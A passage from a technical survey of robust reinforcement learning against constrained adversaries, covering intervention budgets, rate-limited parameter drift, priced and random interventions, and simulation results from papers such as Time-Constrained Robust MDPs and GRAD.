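$$v(s,x)=\max_a\ \inf_{P(s)\in x_s}\ \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+v(s',x')\big].$$

Here $x_s$ contains the choices that $x$ allows at $s$, and $x'$ is what remains of $x$ after the adversary's choice. The players can update $x$ one state at a time, because accounting for past choices in sequence gives the same result as accounting for them all at once. There are at most $\kappa$ times as many augmented states as original ones.

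If two sets are $\kappa$-rectangular for some finite $\kappa$, so are their union, intersection and Cartesian product, although $\kappa$ may be larger. The same holds for the set of all averages of a member of one with a member of the other. Planners can use an intersection to impose both limits together, such as at most three road closures in a month and at most one in the first week, or a union to let the adversary follow either limit.

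Unions can take a lot of computation, as Grand-Clément warns. Suppose that one of $\ell$ weather regimes prevails throughout a run, each with its own s-rectangular set. Every choice the agent sees may rule out some regimes, and the agent must remember which are left. There are up to $2^{\ell}-1$ combinations of remaining regimes, more than a million for 20 regimes.

For limits on timing, $\kappa$ can also greatly overstate the memory needed. For example, suppose a run has one state per step and the adversary may not intervene at two consecutive steps. In chronological order, the players need to remember only whether it intervened at the previous step. But the definition of $\kappa$ covers every choice of $S_0$ and $S^*$, including all odd steps for $S_0$ and all even steps for $S^*$. Different patterns of intervention at the odd steps then block different even steps, so $\kappa$ grows exponentially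 with the length of the run. The count budget avoids this problem because the order of interventions does not affect how many are left. For other timing limits, the automaton gives a better measure of the work.

The automaton also works in endless runs, whereas Grand-Clément considers it unclear how to extend k-rectangularity to them. If the agent could return to a state, the adversary would have to repeat its earlier choice there to stay within a single member of $\mathcal{P}$. Giving every visit its own state would avoid this but would require infinitely many states. As with the count budget, the agent must also see what the adversary has chosen.

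### Budgets spent in fractions

A count treats a tiny change in one probability as a full intervention. In many systems, small deviations happen all the time and only large ones are rare. Mannor and colleagues therefore also considered a budget of which small deviations use up less. If the adversary moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line from the nominal model to the edge of the uncertainty set, it pays $\alpha$. Suppose a machine's nominal chance of breaking down is 2% and the adversary can raise it to 12%. Raising it to 7% costs half a unit, so a budget of 2 pays for four such days. (The method requires that every point on the line from the nominal model to a member of the set also belongs to the set.)

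The remaining budget $d$ can now be any real number between 0 and the initial budget $D$, so the memory is no longer finite. Mannor and colleagues approximate the solution by discretisation, restricting $d$ to a grid of evenly spaced values. One simple scheme uses a grid spacing of $h$ and rounds the amount deducted from the budget at each step down to the nearest grid point. The adversary can still do everything it could before, so the computed value is a safe guarantee. Over $T$ steps, rounding gives the adversary less than $Th$ of extra budget, so the computed value is also no worse than the exact guarantee for a budget of $D+Th$. With $T=100$ and $D=2$, a spacing of 0.001 keeps the error in the budget below 0.1 and needs 2,001 values of $d$.

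The bound based on one-step damage also applies here. If the agent follows the nominal optimal policy and rewards do not depend on the next state, the loss from a deviation is proportional to its size. A deviation of size $\alpha$ therefore causes a loss of at most $\alpha\Delta$, and a budget of $D$ limits the total loss to at most $D\Delta$, even if the adversary splits one large deviation into many small ones.

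### Discounted budgets

In a discounted run, the planner may want to discount the budget as well. Mannor and colleagues let an intervention at step $t$ use up $\beta^{t-1}$ units, for some $\beta$ below 1, so later interventions cost less. If $d$ is the remaining budget measured in units of the current step, then

$$d_{\text{next}}=\frac{d-1}{\beta}\ \text{ after an intervention},\qquad d_{\text{next}}=\frac{d}{\beta}\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

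The unspent budget grows by a constant factor at each step. It can take many fractional values, so this model also needs a grid, but the grid can stop at $1/(1-\beta)$ because an adversary with that much budget can intervene at every step forever.

A discounted budget protects the agent early in a run but not later. With $\beta=0.9$ and a budget of 1, for example, an adversary that intervenes at the first step can never intervene again. If it waits until the second step, it can intervene again at step 23. If it does nothing for the first 22 steps, its budget grows past 10 and it is unrestricted from then on.

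This need not matter if the agent discounts its rewards at least as fast ($\gamma\le\beta$), which Mannor and colleagues assume when they combine discounting with fractional deviations. An intervention at step $t$ then reduces the agent's return by at most $\gamma^{t-1}\Delta$, which is no more than $\Delta$ times the budget the adversary uses for it. The total loss under the nominal optimal policy is therefore again at most $D\Delta$.

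### Long-run average reward

For systems that run indefinitely, operators may care about the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. A fixed total of $k$ interventions then usually has no effect on that average. If the agent can get from any state to any other under the nominal model, it can return to its usual routine after the last intervention. Its total loss from the interventions is then fixed, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. The driver averages 10 per trip on the fast road under any finite number of strikes, while an unrestricted adversary would hold the average down to 6.

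The exception is an irreversible loss. If the agent earns 100 per step until the adversary has permanently disabled two safeguards, a budget of one leaves the average at 100 and a budget of two reduces it to 0. A count budget can therefore be used to find how many interventions it takes to push the agent into a permanently worse part of the state space, but not how much recurring disturbances lower the average.

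That requires a limit that renews over time. With a minimum gap of $g$ steps, the adversary can strike once in every $g$ trips, so the driver's guaranteed average is the larger of 6 and $10(1-1/g)$, which is 8 for a gap of 5. More generally, if the agent loses at most $\Delta$ in total reward before recovering from an intervention, a limit of $m$ interventions in any $K$ steps reduces the average by at most $m\Delta/K$.

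A discounted budget has the opposite problem to a fixed total. The adversary can wait until its budget has grown and then intervene at every step from then on. The early steps do not affect the average, so the agent can guarantee no more than it could against an unrestricted adversary.

### A jammer with limited actions

Control engineers independently studied an adversary with a limit on how often it can act. In *Optimal control in the presence of an intelligent jammer with limited actions*, Gupta, Langbort and Başar (2010) consider a controller that steers a linear system over a communication link, which a jammer can block only a fixed number of times. Both sides see the full state and remember everything. The paper derives a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, and shows that the jammer follows a threshold rule at each step.

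A small example shows where a threshold comes from. Suppose the controller can return the system to 0 at every step, at no cost, unless the jammer blocks the signal. Random shocks of size 1, 2 or 3, equally likely and in either direction, push the system away again. The cost at each step is the square of the deviation. If the jammer blocks the signal when the deviation is $x$, that deviation persists for one more step and adds $x^2$ to the expected cost.

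A jammer with one action left can add 4 by using it at a deviation of 2. If it waits for the next step, it can expect to add $(1+4+9)/3$, or about 4.7. It therefore waits at a deviation of 2 unless this is its last opportunity, but always acts at a deviation of 3. The adversary makes the same comparison in the recursion for the count budget.

The result changes if the jammer can detect whether a transmission is taking place but cannot see the state of the process that the transmitter is reporting. *A dynamic transmitter-jammer game with asymmetric information* (2012) studies this case, again with a limited number of jamming actions. The transmitter's optimal strategy is now the one with a threshold, and the jammer has to randomise under certain conditions.

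### Controllers that tolerate as many disturbances as possible

Researchers in formal synthesis, who compute controllers automatically from a logical specification, have studied the reverse problem. They look for the controller that can withstand the most disturbances and still meet its specification, instead of fixing the number of disturbances and computing the best return. They assume nothing about how often disturbances occur and do not regard them as hostile. But the controller must succeed whenever the disturbances occur, so for a given number of disturbances the problem is the same as facing an adversary with a count budget.

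Dallal, Neider and Tabuada (2016), in *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances*, introduced the problem and solved it for safety specifications, which require the controller never to enter certain positions. Their method relies on a special feature of safety games, which is that one strategy can represent every safe move, so the controller can choose among these moves to avoid harmful disturbances.

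This does not work when the controller also has to achieve something. A delivery robot that never leaves its base avoids every disturbance on the road but delivers nothing. Neider and colleagues extended the result to specifications that include such goals. Their algorithm solves a series of ordinary games without disturbances, and the number of games grows only in proportion to the number of positions. Finding the most resilient controller is therefore little harder than finding one that works without disturbances. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019) addresses the same problem on infinite graphs generated by machines that store information on a stack.

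Neider and colleagues also treat a limit that no automaton of the kind described above can enforce, namely that the number of disturbances is finite but has no known bound. Every finite string satisfies this limit, so the adversary never reaches a point where it must stop. With discounted rewards, the limit does not help the agent, because an adversary that acts for long enough and then stops can bring the return arbitrarily close to $V_{\text{rob}}$. The limit does matter for specifications that depend only on what happens in the long run, since a controller may be able to recover after the last disturbance. To find the positions from which a controller can withstand even infinitely many disturbances, the algorithm solves one more game, against an unrestricted adversary that may cause a disturbance at any of the controller's moves.

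For a large class of specifications, the most resilient controller does not need to count disturbances and can choose its move from the current position alone. The driver had to keep count because the better-paid road was also the riskier one. When the controller can only win or lose, it has no extra pay to weigh against the risk, so the strategy that preserves as much resilience as possible at every position is best for every budget. Neider and colleagues note that the trade-off returns when strategies also differ in quality, because the most resilient strategy may not perform best.

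## What if the adversary may act at every step but must change the environment slowly?

A rate limit $L$ suits gradual changes such as wear on a machine, where the machine changes a little every day and never goes back to normal in between. A count, gap or window limit does not fit such cases, because it divides a run into steps at which the adversary intervenes and steps at which the nominal model holds. Under a rate limit, the players have to track the environment's current parameters instead of counting interventions.

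### One parameter for the whole environment

In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine and colleagues describe the environment by a vector of parameters $\psi$, such as a pendulum's mass and rod length, which may take any value in a set $\Psi$. Each $\psi$ determines the transition probabilities $p_\psi$ for every state and action at once. Between steps, the parameters obey

$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L .$$

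What the adversary may do at a step now depends on the previous value of $\psi$. The solution is the same as for a count budget: add $\psi$ to the state. At the augmented state $(s,\psi)$, the adversary picks a change $b$ of size at most $L$, and the environment then follows $\psi+b$:

$$v(s,\psi)=\max_{\pi(\cdot|s,\psi)}\ \min_{\|b\|\le L}\ \sum_a\pi(a|s,\psi)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_{\psi+b}(s'|s,a)\,v(s',\psi+b)\Big].$$

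The change must also keep $\psi+b$ inside $\Psi$. The choice of $b$ affects the current step and determines where the adversary starts at the next one, so the adversary may do less damage now to get closer to a part of $\Psi$ that is worse for the agent. In this equation the adversary moves before seeing the action, as in s-rectangular models, so the agent may gain by randomising. In the training algorithm that Zouitine and colleagues use, the adversary sees the action first.

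Repeated passes solve this equation too. If two guesses at $v$ differ by at most $e$ at every $(s,\psi)$, then for any policy and any $b$, the resulting right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma e$, because they contain the same rewards and average the guesses over the same next states. Taking the minimum over $b$ and then the maximum over policies cannot increase this difference. Each pass therefore multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, whatever the shape of $\Psi$.

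The solution is also the agent's true guarantee if the adversary can react to the state during the run. The adversary's options depend only on the augmented state $(s,\psi)$, so the problem is an ordinary s-rectangular robust MDP over the augmented states. An adversary that had to fix the whole schedule of $\psi$ in advance would be weaker, so the equation could understate what the agent can guarantee against it.

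The difficulty is memory. An exact table is impossible because $\psi$ varies continuously. A grid needs a spacing of at most $L$, because otherwise the adversary could never leave its starting point. With three parameters that each run from 0 to 1 and $L=0.001$, the grid has about a billion points for every ordinary state. This is why researchers train neural networks for such problems.

We can solve a small version of the driver's problem by hand. Suppose the fast road pays $10(1-\psi)$, where congestion $\psi$ lies between 0 and 1, and the safe road still pays 6. Congestion starts at 0 and can rise by at most $L$ per trip. The trips never end, and $\gamma=0.9$. The adversary's best strategy is to add $L$ on every trip, and the driver should switch to the safe road once the fast one could pay less than 6.

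| Largest change per trip $L$ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee if the driver sees congestion | 99.0 | 90.1 | 71.5 | 65.6 | 60 |
| Guarantee if the driver does not, and follows one fixed rule | 99.0 | 90.0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With $L=0.1$, for example, the fast road yields rewards of 9, 8 and 7 on the first three trips, which adds 5.6 to the 60 that the safe road guarantees. With $L=0.4$, the adversary can cut the fast road's reward to 6 on the first trip, so the limit no longer helps.

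### What the agent can see

The Bellman equation assumes that the agent sees $\psi$, but often it cannot. Zouitine and colleagues therefore train three kinds of agent, all against an adversary that sees $\psi$.

Oracle-TC observes both the state $s$ and the parameters $\psi$. The equation and its convergence proof apply fully to this agent, but using it requires measuring $\psi$ during the run.

Stacked-TC takes $s$ and the previous state and action as input. How fast a pendulum accelerates under a known push depends on its mass and length, so the last transition can partly replace $\psi$. However, one transition may fit many combinations of mass and length, and the convergence proof no longer applies.

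Vanilla TC observes only $s$, like an ordinary robust policy, so the problem is partially observed. An optimal policy that depends on $s$ alone may not exist, and repeated passes may not converge.

The second row of the driver's table corresponds to vanilla TC. There is only one ordinary state, so a driver who cannot see congestion must treat every trip alike. The best such rule is either always fast or always safe, since mixing the two gives a return in between. Not seeing $\psi$ lowers this driver's return by 11.5 at $L=0.05$ but only by about 0.15 at $L=0.01$, where congestion builds up so slowly that discounting makes the later losses unimportant. A driver who remembers the congestion on the last trip, as a Stacked-TC agent might, does as well as one who sees $\psi$, because this driver knows the congestion to within $L$ while on the fast road and no longer needs to know it after leaving.

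### When a slow adversary does as much harm as a fast one

A parameter that never moves satisfies every rate limit, even $L=0$. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, then for each stationary policy some fixed parameter is a worst case. If the adversary can start from that parameter, a rate limit doesn't reduce the harm it can do to the policy. For example, if the driver's congestion starts at 1 instead of 0, the guarantee is 60 for every $L$. Zouitine and colleagues conclude that, under sa-rectangularity, the rate-limited problem always has a solution that also solves the ordinary robust MDP.

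The limit does help when the worst value is far from the starting one, because the adversary needs time to reach it. This delay accounts for the gains in the driver's table.

Limiting the rate of change can also help when changing the parameter does more harm than holding it at any constant value. This requires a set that is not rectangular. In Grand-Clément's two-state example, the agent earns 1 for staying in the same state, and an adversary that alternates destinations keeps the return at 0. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that the adversary sends the agent to the first state.

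If $\lambda$ must stay constant and the agent starts in the first state, its return at $\gamma=0.9$ is

$$\lambda+9\big[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big].$$

The adversary's best constant choice is $\lambda=17/36$, or about 0.47, which leaves the agent about 4.99.

A rate limit on $\lambda$ gives results between these two. After the first step, the agent is in the first state with probability $\lambda_{t-1}$, the adversary's previous choice, so its expected reward is $\lambda_{t-1}\lambda_t+(1-\lambda_{t-1})(1-\lambda_t)$. If $\lambda$ can change by at most $L$ per step, the lowest possible expected reward is $(1-L^2)/2$, which the adversary achieves by alternating between $(1-L)/2$ and $(1+L)/2$.

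| Largest change in $\lambda$ per step | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected reward per step, once the alternation is under way | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.375 | 0 |

The harm from varying the parameter grows with the square of $L$, so even a fairly loose cap of 0.1 removes 99% of it.

### Planning from the current model

*Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) limits how fast the environment can change but doesn't tie the changes to a common parameter, so the transition probabilities and rewards for each state and action can drift separately. For example, a pendulum could be heavy in one state and light in another, but its mass in each state could change only gradually over time.

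Here the Wasserstein distance measures drift in the probabilities. Turning one distribution into another requires moving probability between outcomes, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total of the amount moved times the distance it moves. Over $\tau$ steps, the probabilities may drift by at most $L_p\tau$ and each reward by at most $L_r\tau$.

The agent knows the current model, which the paper calls a snapshot, but not how it will change. The agent plans for the worst possible evolution, takes one action, receives a new snapshot, and plans again. In each plan, the adversary starts from the true current model, so it cannot begin at the worst value.

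The exact worst evolution is hard to compute because each future model restricts the next. Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS) therefore drops the constraint between successive future models and limits only how far each one is from the current snapshot. The model five steps ahead may differ from today's by $5L_p$ and the model six steps ahead by $6L_p$, possibly in the opposite direction, so the planner allows the environment to move by $11L_p$ in a single step. These extra evolutions can only lower the computed worst case, so they make the plan more cautious.

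A shortcut in RATS, however, can make its adversary too weak. To find the worst probabilities at a given step, the algorithm shifts probability to the worst next state from all the others, in proportion to their current probabilities, until it reaches the distance limit. This is exact when there are only two possible next states, but not in general. Suppose that states worth 10 and 1 are equally likely, a third state is worth 0, every pair of states is one unit apart, and the limit is 0.2. RATS takes 0.1 of probability from each of the first two states, which gives an expected value of 4.4. An adversary that took all 0.2 from the state worth 10 would reduce it to 3.5, so the values that RATS computes are not strict guarantees.

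The search is also slow because its running time grows like $(|S||A|)^{d}$ with search depth $d$. With 10 states, 4 actions and a depth of 6, the tree can have about 4 billion end points. Lecarpentier and Rachelson describe scaling up the method as future work.

RATS was tested on a small grid in which an agent starts between two goals, the right one closer, with holes beside the paths. Over time, moves to the left or right may become slippery and send the agent sideways, and a setting $\epsilon$ determines which side gets worse. A planner that assumed the current snapshot would last always went right. It did well when the left side became slippery and badly when the right side did. RATS always went left, where the path was longer but safer against bad changes, and its return varied much less with $\epsilon$. It also had the best average over the worst 5% of runs, beating even a planner that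 knew exactly how the grid would change, because that planner maximised the average over all runs.

### A smoothness bound and its limits

For agents that cannot see $\psi$, Zouitine and colleagues use a similar assumption of bounded change to limit how quickly the worst-case return can move. Let $L_P$ be the most that the transition probabilities for any state and action can change in one step, adding up the absolute changes over all next states, and let $L_r$ be the same for rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's robust objective changes per step by at most

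$$L'=\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,L_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,L_r .$$

The objective at step $t$ is the return the policy would collect if the environment stopped changing at that step, in the worst case over all permitted changes up to then. The theorem therefore limits how fast this worst-case return can change, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy is close to optimal.

The bound is weak for long planning horizons. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L_P=0.001$ and constant rewards, it allows a change of 9.9 per step. Returns can only range from 0 to 100, so after 11 steps the theorem no longer rules anything out. For the theorem to guarantee a total change below 1 over 1,000 steps, $L_P$ would have to be about one ten-millionth.

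Much of this weakness is unavoidable. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step until it fails for good, and its chance of failing at each step rises from 0 to 0.0005. The absolute changes in probability add up to 0.001, and the machine's value falls from 100 to 95.3, nearly half the change that the theorem allows. A tiny but lasting change in a probability can have a large effect because the agent faces it at every later step.

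Applying the bound to MuJoCo, the physics simulator in which Zouitine and colleagues tested their agents, raises another problem. In MuJoCo, the same state and action always lead to the same next state, and a small change in a robot's mass moves that next state slightly. The old and new distributions then have no outcome in common, so the absolute changes in probability add up to 2 however small the shift is. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it also depends on how far the next state moved. This is one of the reasons Lecarpentier and Rachelson give for choosing it.

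### Slow attacks on observations and actions

Abrupt reversals are just as implausible when an attacker disturbs the agent instead of the environment. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give the example of wind that blows hard to the southeast at one moment and to the northwest at the next. Their attacker adds a disturbance $p_t$ to the state that the agent observes or to the action that it takes, subject to two limits:

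$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon .$$

Two disturbances of size $\epsilon$ can differ by at most $2\epsilon$, so the second limit has no effect once $\bar\epsilon$ reaches $2\epsilon$. In most of the experiments $\bar\epsilon$ was $\epsilon/5$, so the attacker needed ten steps to go from one extreme to the other.

The model of Zouitine and colleagues covers disturbed actions but not disturbed observations. Disturbing an action changes where the intended action leads, so $p_t$ can take the role of $\psi$. When observations are disturbed, the environment behaves normally and the agent is mistaken about its own state.

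The second limit can help an attacker that is still learning, as the cap on destroy actions did in *Shielded Analysis*. Liang and colleagues trained attackers with different values of $\bar\epsilon$ against WocaR-PPO, an agent designed to withstand ordinary attacks on its observations. The attack did a lot of damage at $\bar\epsilon=0.02$ and became less effective as they loosened the limit. They suggest that a steady push in one direction is harder to withstand than one that keeps changing direction, and that the attacker finds a good strategy more easily when it has fewer options. A looser limit permits every attack that a tighter one does, so the attackers with looser limits cannot have found their best strategy. An agent's score against a learned attacker can therefore be higher than its score in the worst case.

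Their defence, GRAD, trains a growing collection of agents and attackers. In each round, a new agent learns to do well against a random mixture of the existing attackers, and a new attacker learns to harm a mixture of the existing agents. The algorithm then recalculates both mixtures so that neither side could gain by changing its own. Liang and colleagues prove that this approaches an equilibrium when runs have a fixed length and there are finitely many actions. Their simulated robots have a continuous range of actions, so the proof does not cover them.

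They tested GRAD on five MuJoCo tasks, trained every configuration ten times, and reported the run with the median robustness. Against slow attacks on observations, GRAD scored 45% more on average than the strongest alternative. Against attacks on the actions of a simulated humanoid, its lead was 40% for slow attacks and 17% for ordinary ones. It performed about as well as the other methods without an attack. The main drawback is computation, because training may need several rounds.

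### How rate-limited training performed in simulation

In 2024, Zouitine and colleagues tested what an agent gains and loses by preparing only for slow change. They used five MuJoCo robots and varied three physical properties of each, such as friction or the mass of a body part, over wide ranges. For example, the mass of one front leg of the four-legged robot, Ant, could range from 0.01 to 3.0, while the default was 0.04.

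They rescaled each property to run from 0 to 1 and set $L=0.001$. An episode has 1,000 steps, so a property can cross its whole range in one episode. But the agents were trained with $\gamma=0.99$, which gives most of the weight to the next 100 steps or so, and in 100 steps a property can move by only a tenth of its range.

Each agent trained for 5 million steps, and the authors repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. The main comparison involves these methods:

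- TD3 is a standard learning algorithm, trained with the default properties only.
- Domain randomisation trains on randomly chosen properties and maximises the average return, without an adversary.
- M2TD3 is a robust version of TD3 whose adversary may choose any $\psi$ at every step.
- TC-M2TD3 is the same method with the rate limit, in the three versions described above.

For the slow-adversary test, the authors then trained a new adversary for 5 million steps against each finished agent. They also measured every agent under constant properties, on a grid of 1,000 combinations, and recorded both the worst and the average result. To compare different robots, they rescaled the scores so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1:

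| Method | Slow adversary | Worst constant $\psi$ | Average over constant $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 that sees $\psi$ | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| TC-M2TD3, sees only $s$ | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Stacked-TC-M2TD3 | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Oracle-TC-M2TD3 | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

Training with the rate limit greatly improved performance against the slow adversary. Oracle-TC-M2TD3, which sees $\psi$, reaches 3.07, while M2TD3 reaches only 1.39 when it sees $\psi$ too, so the improvement does not come from seeing $\psi$. The limit did not add to the training time, since TC-M2TD3 and M2TD3 both took about 16 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

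Domain randomisation, which trains without an adversary, beat M2TD3 in this test. It also matched the rate-limited version of RARL, another robust method, which scored 1.46. On Ant, it scored slightly higher than TC-M2TD3 (1.58 against 1.52). M2TD3 seems to have lost more performance by training for sudden jumps, which never occurred in the test, than domain randomisation did by not training for the worst case.

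The averages include an unreliable score for the fifth robot, HumanoidStandup. In the raw results for the slow adversary, M2TD3 does slightly worse on this robot than TD3 (102,839 against 104,877), although the rescaled table gives M2TD3 a 1. Without HumanoidStandup, the rate-limited agent that sees $\psi$ averages 3.41, the one that sees the last transition averages 2.98, and the one that sees only $s$ averages 2.62. The agents with more information then do better, as the theory would suggest, and all three remain well ahead of M2TD3.

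### How much robustness the agent gives up

Averaged over the five robots, TC-M2TD3 did no worse than M2TD3 in the worst constant case, scoring 1.02 against 1.00. This difference is far smaller than the standard deviations across seeds, which were 0.68 and 1.01.

The average conceals a severe loss on one robot. On Ant, TC-M2TD3 scored −0.06 in the worst constant case, no better than an agent with no robust training. The raw scores in Zouitine and colleagues' tables show what it exchanged for this:

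| Ant, raw score | Average over constant $\psi$ | Worst constant $\psi$ | Slow adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 5,577 | 2,323 | 5,622 |
| TC-M2TD3 | 7,367 | −271 | 7,181 |

TC-M2TD3 gained about 1,800 points on average and lost about 2,600 in the worst case. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it did better on both measures, and its worst constant score was 3,287, compared with 2,032 for M2TD3. Whether a rate limit reduces robustness therefore depends heavily on the robot.

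The Ant scores also show that the slow adversary was weak. An adversary that could start at the worst combination would hold TC-M2TD3 to a score of −271 by keeping $\psi$ constant, which the rate limit allows. The trained adversary held the score only to 7,181, close to the average over constant properties. On four of the five robots, the score against the slow adversary was within 10% of that average, and on HalfCheetah it was 23% lower. Either the runs seldom started near the worst combinations or the adversary failed to find them. According to the paper, the adversary's training had levelled off, but that does not show that it had found the best attack.

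The starting point may also explain the loss on Ant. If training runs begin at random values of $\psi$ and the limit is very tight, the adversary can hardly change anything within the agent's planning horizon. The worst corner of $\Psi$ then affects only the few runs that begin near it, so training does little to prepare the agent for it. At $L=0$, such training would be the same as domain randomisation, and the two methods gave similar results on Ant.

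An agent that sees $\psi$ could in principle avoid this loss. A rate-limited adversary is weaker than an unrestricted one, so the exact solution of the Bellman equation is at least $V_{\text{rob}}$ for every starting $\psi$. Since the adversary may keep $\psi$ constant, an optimal Oracle-TC policy would also achieve at least $V_{\text{rob}}$ under every constant $\psi$. Oracle-TC-M2TD3's score of 0.39 is therefore probably due in part to imperfect training, since a neural network may learn little about combinations that rarely occur in training.

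None of these tests used an adversary that could jump to the worst $\psi$ at every step, which is the threat M2TD3 is trained for. The closest test used a random drift of up to 0.1 per step, a hundred times faster than in training. TC-M2TD3 beat M2TD3 on all five robots under this drift. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, even TD3 scored 1,944 to M2TD3's 1,018, so M2TD3's caution lowered its score there as well. But the drift was random, not chosen to hurt the agent, so the test does not measure how an agent trained for slow change would do against an adversary that moves quickly.

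## What if interventions carry a price or happen at random instead of being counted?

A count budget requires the players to keep a counter, and a rate limit requires them to track the environment's parameters. They need to do neither if the adversary can intervene as often as it likes but pays a price $c$ each time, or if it can intervene only at randomly chosen steps. These two models are easier to solve than one with a count budget, but neither caps the number of interventions in a single run.

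### Paying for each intervention

Suppose the adversary minimises the agent's return plus $c$ for every intervention, with the price discounted like a reward. Let $v^c(s)$ be the value of state $s$ in this game, and $V^c$ the value at the start. In the notation used for the count budget,

$$v^c(s)=\max_a\ \min\Big\{\bar r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar p(s'|s,a)\,v^c(s'),\ \ c+\min_{(p,r)\in\mathcal{U}_s}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v^c(s')\Big]\Big\}.$$

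The first term is the value if the adversary leaves the nominal model in place, and the second is the value if it intervenes, including the penalty $c$. The adversary therefore intervenes only where doing so lowers the agent's value by more than $c$, counting later consequences.

Both terms use the same function $v^c$ because the price of an intervention is always $c$, however many came before. With a count budget, the second term had to use the value for $d-1$, since each intervention left fewer for later. With a price, the adversary can always choose either the nominal model or any alternative available at that state and action, with $c$ added to the alternative's reward. The problem is therefore an ordinary sa-rectangular robust MDP over the original states, and the agent has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic.

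As $c$ approaches 0, $V^c$ approaches the unrestricted value. An adversary that intervenes at every step pays at most $c/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so

$$V_{\text{rob}}\ \le\ V^c\ \le\ V_{\text{rob}}+\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

At the other extreme, once $c$ reaches the one-step damage $\Delta$, no intervention against the nominal optimal policy is worth its price, and $V^c=V_0$.

Between these limits, $V^c$ can overstate what the agent earns, because it includes the price as if the agent received it. In the example with the fast and the safe road, at $c=8$ the adversary strikes on every fast trip, since it pays 8 to destroy 10. The equation values each of these trips at 8, more than the 6 from the safe road, so a driver who maximizes $V^c$ takes the fast road and earns nothing.

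This accounting makes sense when one player actually pays the other. *Numerical approximations of the value of zero-sum stochastic differential impulse controls game* (2024) studies a continuous-time game of this kind, in which a player who intervenes pays a cost that the other player gains. But a driver receives no payment when a storm hits. If the price matters only to the adversary, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the driver should stay on the safe road until $c$ reaches 10, instead of switching to the fast road at 6 as in the zero-sum version.

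When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces a single-agent problem of deciding when acting is worth the cost. *Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for an agent that pays whenever it acts, such as an investor who pays a fee on each trade. It proves that repeatedly applying a similar Bellman equation converges to the optimal value. The agent should act exactly where the value of acting now, net of the cost, equals the best value it can attain.

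The learning method LICRA trains one policy to decide whether to act and another to choose the action. In an investment problem with 75 steps and a fee of 1 per trade, a version built on PPO, a standard method, reached an average final score of 26.4, compared with 19.6 for PPO alone. In a driving test, three stretches of road had increasing penalties for driving too slowly. As the fixed cost of accelerating or braking rose, the agent prioritized the stretch with the highest penalty. An adversary facing a higher price would likewise save its interventions for the states where they do the most harm.

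### Interventions at random moments

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) study an adversary that, with probability $\alpha$ at each step, replaces the agent's action with one of its own. They compare this to someone suddenly pushing a robot.

The same idea works for any uncertainty set. If chance decides after the agent has acted whether the adversary may intervene, the Bellman equation becomes

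$$v(s)=\max_a\Big\{(1-\alpha)\Big[\bar r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar p(s'|s,a)v(s')\Big]+\alpha\min_{(p,r)\in\mathcal{U}_s}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)v(s')\Big]\Big\}.$$

The adversary cannot save an opportunity for later, so it does as much harm as it can whenever its turn comes. For the driver, the fast road yields $10(1-\alpha)$ on average and the safe road yields 6, so the fast road is best when $\alpha$ is below 0.4. The same threshold applies on every trip, because the risk does not depend on how many trips remain or how many strikes have already occurred.

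If the next state is drawn from the adversary's choice $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and from $\bar p$ otherwise, its distribution is the mixture $(1-\alpha)\bar p+\alpha p$. Random activation is therefore equivalent to an unrestricted adversary with a smaller uncertainty set, in which each alternative has moved most of the way back to the nominal model when $\alpha$ is small. If the original set is sa-rectangular, so is the smaller one, and the agent has a stationary, deterministic optimal policy that needs no memory.

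*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) describes such sets as closely related to limits on total variation, the share of probability that the adversary moves between outcomes. But random activation takes probability from every outcome in proportion to how likely it is, as the shortcut in RATS does, while an adversary with a total-variation limit can do more harm by taking that probability only from the best outcomes.

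### When the adversary can only take over the agent's actions

In the model of Tessler and colleagues, the adversary can choose only from the agent's own actions. Let $q(s,a)$ be the value of carrying out action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$v(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b q(s,b).$$

Within a step, neither side's choice affects what the other should do, so it does not matter who moves first and neither side gains by randomising.

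This structure also simplifies the computation. Tessler and colleagues alternate between finding the agent's best policy against the current adversary and shifting the adversary a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its best one-step reply. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. With $\eta=1$ this factor is $\gamma$, as in ordinary value iteration. With smaller shifts, the method converges more slowly but may be less sensitive to errors.

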